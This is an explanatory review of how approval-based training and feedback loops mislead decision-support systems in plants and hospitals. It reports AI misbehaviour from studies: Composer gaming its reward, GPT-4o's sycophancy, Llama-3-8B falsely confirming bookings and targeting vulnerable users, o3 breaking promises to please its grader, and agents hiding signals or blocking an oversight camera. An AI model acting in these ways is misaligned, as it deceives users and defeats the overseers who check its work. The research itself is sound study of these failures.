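But suspicion can cause overjustification. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. A user who distrusts silence will still rate the run with the log higher, so the agent learns to produce one every time. A plant adviser could similarly learn to attach six trend charts to a simple valve change. The operator would find the advice more convincing but take longer to act on it.

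Software can correct for what evaluators don't see if it has a description of what they believe. In four simulated versions of these examples, Lang and colleagues gave the learning method an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs. It chose the best action in three, while the ordinary method chose it in none. In the fourth, the ratings fitted several sets of goals, because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. Small mistakes in the description do limited harm if the ratings would be enough to identify the right goals with an exact one. But nobody has an exact description of what a control-room operator believes, so it is probably more practical to show some evaluators the full record and compare their ratings with the operators'.

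### Flaws that users expose, and flaws they like

Cursor's developers found that their coding agent, Composer, had exploited its reward in two ways. In one case, they had been discarding any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting such requests as failures.

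Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward. The car in the takeover experiments had similarly avoided penalties by staying parked.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done, so each attempt to exploit the reward works as a bug report. They also report modest benefits from training on users' responses. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The argument is convincing for failures that users notice and dislike, but weaker for flaws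 they enjoy.

That happened with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

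The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

A simple calculation shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 point from the main signal and 0 from user ratings, while a flattering answer earns 0 from the main signal and 2 from ratings. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

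The company's checks also relied partly on approval. Its standard tests looked good, and people seemed to like the new model in a trial with a small number of users. A trial that measures approval can't be expected to catch a model that has become too good at winning it, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well.

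OpenAI later said it would test for sycophancy before each release and could block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. A hospital could apply the same rule by letting a senior pharmacist stop an update that doctors like.

### Targeting the people who can be influenced

The GPT-4o update affected users in general, and the company noticed within days. Harm to a small group could go unnoticed for much longer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this possibility by training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations, received positive or negative ratings and was trained on the results.

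In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error. After training, the model often told them the booking had succeeded, and sometimes tried to talk them out of travelling. This is the kind of deceptive inflation Lang and colleagues describe.

In another setting, users told the model that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. The researchers made a small share of these users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings when the model encouraged them, while the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else appropriately. The descriptions hinted that gameable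 users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without those hints.

A fault this narrow is hard to find. If 2 per cent of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish the model trained with 2 per cent gameable users from the original.

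The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by mixing in ordinary safety data, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training set. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

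The researchers used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what training can do with such users but not how many exist. But the mechanism can work with only a few, and it could occur in a control room. If an adviser receives the operator's identity as an input, it can learn that one operator accepts anything that avoids a shutdown while another checks every figure. Engineers should think carefully before letting identity influence the advice. Removing the name may not prevent this, because the time of day can reveal who is on shift.

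### Learning what the grader wants

A more general danger is that a capable model learns to work out what its grader (a person or a program) rewards and does that, whatever the task. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that shares its developers' aims, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what the grader rewards from what the developer wants by changing a model's beliefs about each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool that they needed to finish a programming job.

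The researchers did this with versions saved early and late in one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The figures are the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Version | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader much more closely, even when it believed the company's leadership wanted the opposite. A test that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports had a similar result. In 14 sets of tasks measuring harmless choices of programming style, the model's tendency to follow the grader grew on average during training, although the evidence was mixed on some sets. This training run focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simple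 mathematical model, suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied.

An operator's approval is another grade for an adviser built on such a model. The adviser might behave well where operators check its work and differently where it has learned that they don't. By contrast, a bandit that chooses among twelve valve actions has no concept of a grader, so it can exploit a flawed reward only by trial and error.

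### From chatbot users to trained operators

Most of this evidence comes from chatbots and coding agents, and none of these studies tested trained operators in a plant or hospital. The mathematics still applies in those settings, because it depends only on how approval relates to true value, but the size of the effect would probably be different.

Unlike chatbot users, operators have some protection against flattery. They are trained, they are accountable for the result, and they can often see within minutes that advice was bad, as when a reactor keeps heating up after they follow a recommendation. An adviser that picks from a fixed list of actions can also do little to flatter them. These protections are weakest when harm is slow or rare, or when the adviser writes its own explanations.

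The pleasing term is also likely to take a different form, because a busy operator probably cares less about compliments than about fewer interruptions and less work. A system rewarded for approval might therefore suppress unwelcome warnings, as in the data-centre example, where a higher display threshold hid seven serious faults.

Plants produce few alarms, which limits how strongly a system can optimise against operators' live responses. Engineers could remove that limit by training a reward model on a few thousand operator judgments and then running millions of simulated steps against it.

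### Ways to reduce the problem

Approval still has value as a reward. Reward models built from human judgments favoured truthful answers on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested, and an expert's preferences clearly improved the penicillin controller. Operators also know things that no sensor records. Outcomes would be a better reward in principle, but the most serious ones are often too slow or too rare to train on.

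Designers can therefore combine approval with other evidence. In the example of the three recommendations, suppose a model of the plant predicts that resetting the alarm and carrying on will cause overheating, so the software deducts points from that recommendation. If it deducts one point, the bad recommendation still has the highest score. Deducting three puts it below the careful recommendation, and with 100 drafts the average true value rises from 4.2 to almost 8. The second signal can be imperfect, but it has to be strong enough to change the order and stay strong enough when developers add other rewards, as the GPT-4o update showed. For known dangers, a fixed rule like the data-centre program's is safer than a deduction.

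Designers can also limit optimisation by considering fewer drafts or keeping the new policy closer to the old one. In the example, stopping at 20 drafts gives nearly all of the benefit. But the approval score doesn't show when to stop, so someone has to measure the true value of at least a sample of recommendations.

A third method changes how far ahead the system plans. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a system can learn to take a harmless-looking step now because it makes a later reward easier to get. An adviser might learn to recommend a higher alarm limit, for example, because its next fifty recommendations would then meet with fewer objections. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be:

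reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's forecast of its usefulness

Later rewards never count towards earlier steps. The system can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only the steps that make sense to the overseer in advance. An engineer who saw no good reason to raise the alarm limit would give that step a low rating, and fewer objections later couldn't make up for it.

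The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning points for each test passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs could pass. With MONA, it earned fewer points but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

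In the second, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide clues to nationality in the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect the decision.

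The third was a simple grid world in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in a second box, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in only one.

MONA may reduce performance, because a system won't learn good strategies that its overseers don't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where they advise improving monitoring first. MONA also doesn't help when a single recommendation is pleasing but wrong. If an operator approves "reset the alarm and carry on" because it sounds sensible, MONA still rewards that recommendation.

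Other researchers have proposed reducing sycophancy by showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it. This could expose the bad recommendation, but it conflicts with MONA, which requires the overseer's forecast to be independent of what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based the forecast in the loan experiment on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the first model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned.

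## What the approval log leaves out

Even if every operator at the reactor checks each recommendation carefully and nobody rewards the adviser for pleasing them, the approval log could still mislead, because it depends on what the adviser showed and what the operators then did. It doesn't include responses to advice that nobody saw, outcomes of actions that nobody took, or a noise that made an operator change course. When a warning prevents a problem, the log records the warning but not the problem it prevented.

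### Advice that nobody saw

Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, point out that a filter can adjust when people reject something irrelevant it showed them, but gets no response when it hides something relevant. This happened with recommendations below the data-centre program's threshold. Nasraoui and Shafto call the items with little or no chance of appearing a "blind spot".

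Retraining can make this worse. The 2026 paper *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a small example in which a decision-maker sees outcomes only for the cases a model accepts. Every accepted case turns out well, so the model always fits the data better when it is more confident. Retraining therefore pushes the model's one setting to its highest permitted value, and the rejected cases, which might have corrected it, never enter the data.

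Showing operators a small random share of what the system would normally hide partly fixes this. Suppose the adviser shows 1 per cent of its hidden recommendations, and one alarm in 500 comes from a fault it wrongly ignores. At 144 alarms a day, an operator would see such a case about once a year. Operators would therefore correct common mistakes much sooner than rare ones. Random display is fairly safe, though, since an unnecessary recommendation usually takes only a little attention.

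Most evidence on such remedies comes from software that recommends films, music or products. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy over repeated retraining or on live users. This shortage matters because some remedies work at first but fail after many rounds of retraining.

### Outcomes of actions that nobody took

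When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain the *selective labels* problem, in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, note that hiring software similarly learns only about the people a company hired, and lending software only about those who received loans.

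Suppose the adviser at the plant recommends "keep running" for 100 vibrating pumps. Operators accept 80 of the recommendations, and four of those pumps fail within a week. They override the other 20 and stop the pumps. The failure rate among accepted recommendations is 5 per cent. If all 100 pumps had kept running, the rate could have been anywhere from 4 per cent (if none of the 20 stopped pumps would have failed) to 24 per cent (if all of them would have).

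The 5 per cent figure is more misleading when the operators are good, because they stop the pumps most likely to fail. The true rate is then probably well above 5 per cent, and an adviser that learned only from the accepted cases would underestimate how dangerous its advice is.

More data of the same kind would not narrow the range. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to calculate such ranges for the average loss in the worst cases, which matters more in a plant than the overall average. It also ranks missing outcomes by how much learning each one would reduce the uncertainty per unit of cost. An engineer could use such a ranking to decide which of the 20 stopped pumps to take apart and inspect.

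Missing outcomes also make it hard to choose between models. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may end treatment because they expect no recovery, and then nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) found that models with similar accuracy on patients whose outcomes were known could make drastically different predictions for the rest. Testing these models on known outcomes would not show which one to prefer, although the choice could affect whether a patient's treatment continues.

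### What operators know and the system doesn't

An operator on a 6 a.m. inspection round hears a pump rattling, returns to the control room and overrides the recommendation to keep it running. No microphone recorded the rattle. After a few such mornings, the log shows a cluster of overrides soon after six, and an adviser that uses the time of day as an input learns to recommend stopping pumps at that hour. The hour does predict overrides in the log, but if the plant moves the round to 4 a.m., the adviser will recommend stopping healthy pumps at six and still miss the rattling ones.

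Statisticians call the rattle a confounder because it affects both the operator's decision and the pump's chance of failing. Confounders can also make a response look more effective than it was. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a study of alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After statistical adjustment, patients whose care teams confirmed the alert within three hours had an 18.7 per cent lower risk of dying in hospital than patients whose teams did not. The review rated the study at serious risk of bias, because staff probably respond faster to patients who look sicker and on shifts with more staff.

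Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose that speed makes no difference at all:

| Shift | Alerts | Prompt responses | Death rate | Deaths after a prompt response | Deaths after a slow response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 1,000 | 800 | 10% | 80 | 20 |
| Short-staffed | 1,000 | 400 | 15% | 60 | 90 |
| Both | 2,000 | 1,200 | 12.5% | 140 | 110 |

The death rate is 11.7 per cent after a prompt response and 13.8 per cent after a slow one, so responding promptly appears to cut deaths by 15 per cent. If the log recorded staffing, software could compare prompt and slow responses on shifts with similar staffing, and the difference would disappear. Software can't adjust for a patient's grey skin or a relative's worried phone call unless somebody writes them down.

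The log also omits how operators perceive results. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a simulated user who learns by trial and error but misreads some results in a fixed way. Suppose an action succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the user notices every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. The user then behaves exactly like an accurate observer of an action that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The researchers proved that no method that uses only the user's actions can reliably distinguish the two users. An adviser would need to see the actual results as well as the operators' choices.

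### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose a vibration pattern appears in 100 pumps a year, and 40 of them fail if nobody acts. The adviser estimates the risk from past data and displays a warning if the estimate is at least 20 per cent. Operators act on 80 of every 100 warnings, and their action always prevents the failure. Of the 20 pumps they leave alone, eight (40 per cent) fail. At the end of each year, engineers retrain the adviser on all the data so far.

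| Year | Estimated risk at the start | Warnings | Failures in the year | Failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adviser | – | None | 40 | 40 of 100 |
| 1 | 40% | 100 | 8 | 48 of 200 |
| 2, after the first retraining | 24% | 100 | 8 | 56 of 300 |
| 3, after the second retraining | 19% | None | 40 | 96 of 400 |

The pumps were just as dangerous in year 3 as at the start. But no failure followed 92 of every 100 warnings, so the estimated risk fell below the limit and the adviser stopped warning. This caused 32 avoidable failures, which pushed the next estimate back up to 24 per cent, so the warnings returned in year 4. If engineers had used only the latest year's data, the estimate would have dropped to 8 per cent after the first retraining, and the warnings would have stopped a year earlier.

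More effective advice makes the problem worse. If operators had acted on every warning, there would have been no failures in year 1, and the adviser would have had no recent evidence that the pattern was dangerous. An operator who remembers two years of apparently needless warnings may also be glad when they stop.

One possible correction is to use only the warnings that operators left alone. Eight of those 20 pumps failed each year, which gives the true risk of 40 per cent. But this works only if the 20 pumps resemble the other 80. Experienced operators probably leave alone the pumps that sound healthy, which would make the estimate too low.

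Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that adds the prevented events back. For the share of alerts that are correct, it is

corrected share = observed share − (effect of the system on the event rate) / (share of cases with an alert)

Suppose the plant has 1,000 pumps, including the 100 with the pattern. The observed share is 8 per cent. A tenth of the pumps receive a warning, and the warnings prevent 32 failures a year, which lowers the failure rate across all pumps by 3.2 percentage points. The corrected share is 0.08 + 0.032/0.10 = 0.40.

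In the researchers' simulations, the observed share was about 65 per cent too low when the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, while the corrected share stayed close to the true value. But the method needs a good estimate of how much the treatment helps. That estimate assumes the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, an assumption nobody can test from the records alone.

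### Retraining hospital models on altered data

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this problem with hospital records in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*. In hospitals, a prediction can cause the outcome it predicted. They considered a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. Doctors who trust the prediction give the patient palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The next version of the model then learns from this death as if the prediction had been right.

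The researchers used data on 31,269 intensive-care patients in Boston, about 10 per cent of whom died. They trained a model, set it to flag 20 per cent of survivors by mistake, and relabelled those survivors as deaths before each update. In a batch of 1,000 patients with 100 real deaths, that would add 180 false ones. The model's false-alarm rate kept rising with further updates when the simulated doctors followed every prediction. It rose more slowly when they sometimes relied on their own judgment.

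The change did not show up in the AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives. It stayed roughly constant because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, even as it flagged more and more of them.

In another comparison, a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better than one retrained each year on data that its own mistakes had altered. With unaltered data, yearly retraining was clearly better than no updating. The researchers call their study a worst-case analysis. A plant could create a similar loop if it recorded every precautionary stop as a breakdown, because its records would then count each false warning that operators obeyed as correct.

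Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated warnings that prevent deaths. They divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period and applied it to the next. They changed the recorded outcome to survival for a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted. They then retrained the model, adjusted it to catch 90 per cent of deaths, and repeated the process.

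Even when only 5 per cent of correct warnings saved a life, one retraining reduced the model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and raised the share of survivors it wrongly flagged from 56 to 73 per cent. Prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline, because the simulation also changed the outcome to death for up to 1 per cent of patients correctly predicted to survive, to represent neglect.

The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), covers 130,000 admissions to hospitals in New York and Boston. After one retraining, the share of survivors correctly left unflagged fell by 9 to 39 per cent of its original value, depending on the conditions. Acting on one model's predictions could also distort the data for another. When a system that predicted kidney injury had already been in use, the same measure fell by 8 to 15 per cent for a new model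 that predicted deaths, because preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths.

The two groups reached different conclusions about repairing the data. Adam and colleagues got the best results by dropping every patient the model had flagged. Vaid and colleagues found that dropping patients whose doctors had acted on a warning helped but didn't fully restore performance. Marking those patients with an extra input also helped in some tests, but the model tended to rely too heavily on it. Both remedies work better if the hospital records which warnings doctors followed. Without such records, engineers may have to discard the data of everyone who triggered a warning, including many of the sickest patients.

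In a later study, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch and checked what they did next. Since 2020, CHARTwatch has predicted which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They took more clinical action when they agreed with an alert.

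The researchers used these findings to choose realistic settings for a retraining simulation. The loss in AUC was under 2 per cent at any one retraining, much smaller than in Vaid and colleagues' example, but losses accumulated over repeated retraining. Excluding patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate seemed to help. The study covered one hospital and the retraining was simulated, but it suggests that the damage depends heavily on how often alerts change what happens, which a plant would have to measure for itself.

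Never retraining a model can also hurt its performance. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested models on six years of past emergency-department data. Models retrained every six months had an average AUC of 0.893, compared with 0.875 for a model that stayed fixed. The models had no influence on these past patients, so retraining could track real changes without learning from the models' own effects.

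### Estimating the value of an action from logged cases

Some of the missing information is recoverable if the system has tried different actions in similar situations. The standard method is inverse-propensity weighting, which gives more weight to cases in which the logged action was unlikely. To estimate the average reward of a new policy that always picks one action in each situation, software calculates

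estimate = (1/n) Σ rᵢ / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where *n* is the number of logged cases, rᵢ is the outcome of case *i* and p(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the old policy would take the logged action in that situation. The sum includes only the cases where the logged action matches the new policy's choice. If an action had a one-in-ten chance, each case in which it occurred stands in for ten.

For example, engineers want to know how often cutting the feed would succeed if operators did it after every alarm. The log contains 200 alarms:

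| Alarm | Cases | Feed cuts | Successes | Chance of a feed cut | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 9/0.1 = 90 |
| Severe | 100 | 50 | 30 | 0.5 | 30/0.5 = 60 |

The raw success rate is 39 out of 60, or 65 per cent, but this gives too much weight to severe alarms, because operators cut the feed more often during them. The two kinds of alarm are equally common, so the weighted estimate is (90 + 60)/200 = 75 per cent.

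Now suppose nobody has ever cut the feed after a severe alarm. The severe cases add nothing to the sum, so the formula gives 90/200, or 45 per cent, as if every feed cut after a severe alarm would fail. Leaving out severe alarms gives 90 per cent, but that figure applies only to mild ones. The true figure for all alarms could be between 45 and 95 per cent. Dividing by the probability of a feed cut can't help, because after a severe alarm that probability is zero and there is no outcome to divide.

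Rare actions are also a problem. If operators had cut the feed after just one of the 100 severe alarms, that case would have a weight of 100, and its success or failure would move the estimate by 50 percentage points.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which analysts can recover an exact answer from selected outcomes. The first, strict overlap, requires every relevant case to have a minimum chance of revealing its outcome. The second requires that, among cases with the same recorded details, whether an outcome is visible does not depend on what it would be. A judge can break the second condition by acting on something outside the case file, as can an operator who responds to a rattle that the log doesn't record. Weighting then uses the wrong probabilities, however many cases the log contains.

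Safety-critical systems often fail both conditions. If an adviser always gives the same advice in the same situation, the actions taken there vary only when operators depart from that advice, usually for a reason. The actions that matter most in an emergency, such as shutting down the whole reactor, may be ones that nobody has tried.

### Withholding advice at random

A designer can solve much of this by having the software hide some warnings at random, such as one in ten. The hidden cases resemble the others on average, including in ways that no sensor records, so their outcomes show what happens without a warning. In the pump example, engineers would see that about 40 per cent of the pumps with hidden warnings fail, and this estimate would not drop as the other warnings prevented failures.

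But withholding ten of the 100 warnings each year would cause about three extra failures (four instead of 0.8), and the estimate would still have a standard error of about 15 percentage points after the first year. A company might accept that for cheap pumps with backups. If an explosion follows one alarm in 10,000, a plant with 1,000 alarms a year would withhold 100 warnings annually and could expect an explosion among them about once a century, so the experiment would put people at risk and teach the adviser almost nothing.

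The same objection applies in hospitals. Ansari and colleagues describe random withholding as a perpetual trial and warn that it may endanger patients once doctors rely on a system. Adam and colleagues expect clinics to reject randomised predictions, partly because two similar patients could receive different predictions and doctors would lose trust.

The case for randomising is stronger before anyone knows whether a system helps. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes the CONCERN trial, which randomised groups of patients to test a warning system based on nurses' notes. In preliminary results, mortality was 35.6 per cent lower with the system. A before-and-after comparison would have been less convincing, because other changes in care could have explained the difference. But if the result holds, about 36 of every 100 deaths in the comparison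 group might have been avoidable. Withholding the system from some patients was defensible while its benefit was uncertain, but doing so every year to supply training data would be much harder to justify.

### Safer ways to fill the gaps

Engineers can still randomise where the stakes are low. An adviser could vary the timing of lubrication reminders, or choose at random between two valve settings that engineers consider equally safe. This gives clean evidence about those choices but little about emergencies. A late reminder that does a pump no harm in normal operation may lead to damage when the cooling has failed.

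Another option is to ask operators what they intend to do before showing them the advice. If an operator enters "stop the pump" and the adviser then recommends the same thing, the advice probably didn't prevent the failure. If the operator enters "keep running" and changes course after seeing the advice, it may have. The first answer also can't reflect automation bias towards that advice. Ansari and colleagues' method depends on the same distinction, because a system can affect outcomes only in cases where it changes the treatment. The extra step takes time, so it suits slow decisions better than urgent ones, such as how to respond to an overheating reactor. It also can't show whether the pump would have failed.

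A short list of reason codes, such as "unusual noise", "information from a colleague" and "already dealt with", can capture some of what the sensors miss. An engineer who saw "unusual noise" beside the 6 a.m. overrides would know that the time of day wasn't the reason for them, and might install a microphone. But operators can easily pick meaningless reasons, as the hospital staff did when dismissing allergy alerts. Accepting "not sure" as an answer would remove one cause of this.

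People who did not see the advice can also review the outcome. After a cardiac arrest, for instance, specialists can judge whether a patient who died after treatment ended might have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such judgments to evaluate models, but keeps these patients separate from those whose outcomes are certain. The separation matters because the experts are guessing and may share the beliefs that led the doctors to stop treatment.

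Inspecting the machine is sometimes a better check. If an operator stops a pump after a warning, a mechanic who doesn't know about the warning can open the pump and look at the bearing. A cracked bearing means the warning was probably right, even though the pump never failed. The engineers can then record the case as a prevented failure instead of a false alarm. Inspecting every stopped pump would be expensive, but even a random sample would help keep the estimated risk from falling just because the warnings worked.

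## How operators change over time

*Operator drift* is a change, over months or years, in how operators respond to the same situation and recommendation. It is slower than fatigue, which sets in within one session. A system that learns from approvals treats a rising approval rate as a sign that its advice has improved, even if only the operators have changed.

### Three causes of the same trend

Suppose operators accept the recommendation "keep the pump running" 60 per cent of the time in January and 75 per cent of the time in December. At least three things could have happened:

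| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The plant changed | Mechanics fitted better bearings, so more of the vibrating pumps are safe to run | Let the system learn the new rate |
| Operators changed for their own reasons | The night shift lost a worker, and stopping a pump takes two people | Keep the old standard and fix the staffing |
| The system changed the operators | The advice was usually right, so operators stopped going out to listen to the pump | Stop learning from these approvals and bring back independent checks |

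The log contains the same extra acceptances in all three cases. A system that adapts automatically gives the first response every time, which is wrong in the other two cases. Several causes can also operate at once.

### Rising override rates in hospitals

*Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues) studied 611,192 alerts from two Boston hospitals. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 83.3 per cent of them in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013, although the hospitals made no major systematic change to the rules that trigger alerts.

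A growing share of repeated alerts could explain some or all of the rise in overrides, even if prescribers were no less careful than before. Prescribers overrode 77.4 per cent of first-time alerts and 89.7 per cent of repeated ones. If those two rates had stayed fixed while repeats grew from 48 to 83 per cent of all alerts, the overall rate would have risen just as much. Repeats made up about 72 per cent of alerts over the whole decade, which is consistent with a shift like this.

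A rising override rate can hide an increase in the number of alerts that prescribers act on. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, found that drug-allergy alerts for opioid painkillers increased from 10,500 in 2004 to 55,048 in 2013, when prescribers overrode 89.7 per cent of them. The researchers suggest two explanations, more opioid prescribing, which is a change in treatment, and alert fatigue, which is an effect of the alerts themselves. Prescribers acted on a smaller share of the alerts in 2013 than at the start of the period, but they cancelled more orders after an alert, about 5,700 compared with roughly 1,600.

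Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed a new alert design at a hospital in Seoul for its first 18 months. The software displayed warnings beneath the prescription instead of interrupting the doctor, and counted an alert as overridden if the doctor left the order unchanged. Doctors overrode 61.9 per cent of 2.7 million alerts. The override rate began to rise at month 12, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

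The study included only doctors who prescribed in every month, so new staff can't explain the rise. The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts, which fits the idea that the alerts wore them down. But the researchers didn't check whether the overrides were appropriate, and they couldn't rule out a change in the alert rules. Doctors may also have learned which alerts they could safely ignore.

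### Reliance and lost skill

An operator who has lost the skill to spot bad advice will accept more of it. The best-known evidence that AI can erode an operator's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced software that points out possible growths, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 examinations they did without the software.

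Each of the three causes could have contributed. The patients in the two periods differed, but the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. Venet Osmani points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been rushed or tired, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years.

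The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that because rates fell at several centres and among most of the doctors, the fall suggests a real change in behaviour. They were surprised that centres with higher starting rates had larger falls. Chance could partly explain this, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

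| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small effect.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may look less carefully while they are used to having help, then return to their old habits when it ends. Such reliance is easier to reverse than lost skill, but it could still be dangerous in a plant, because operators would have no time to readjust if the adviser failed during an emergency. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning,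 found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

### Learning a system's bias

People can also adopt a system's mistakes. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on these answers said "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

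A new group of people then worked with the network, each giving an answer, seeing the network's answer and having the chance to change their own. Before working with the network, they answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While they worked with it, the answers they gave before seeing the network's were "sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average, and 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such drift.

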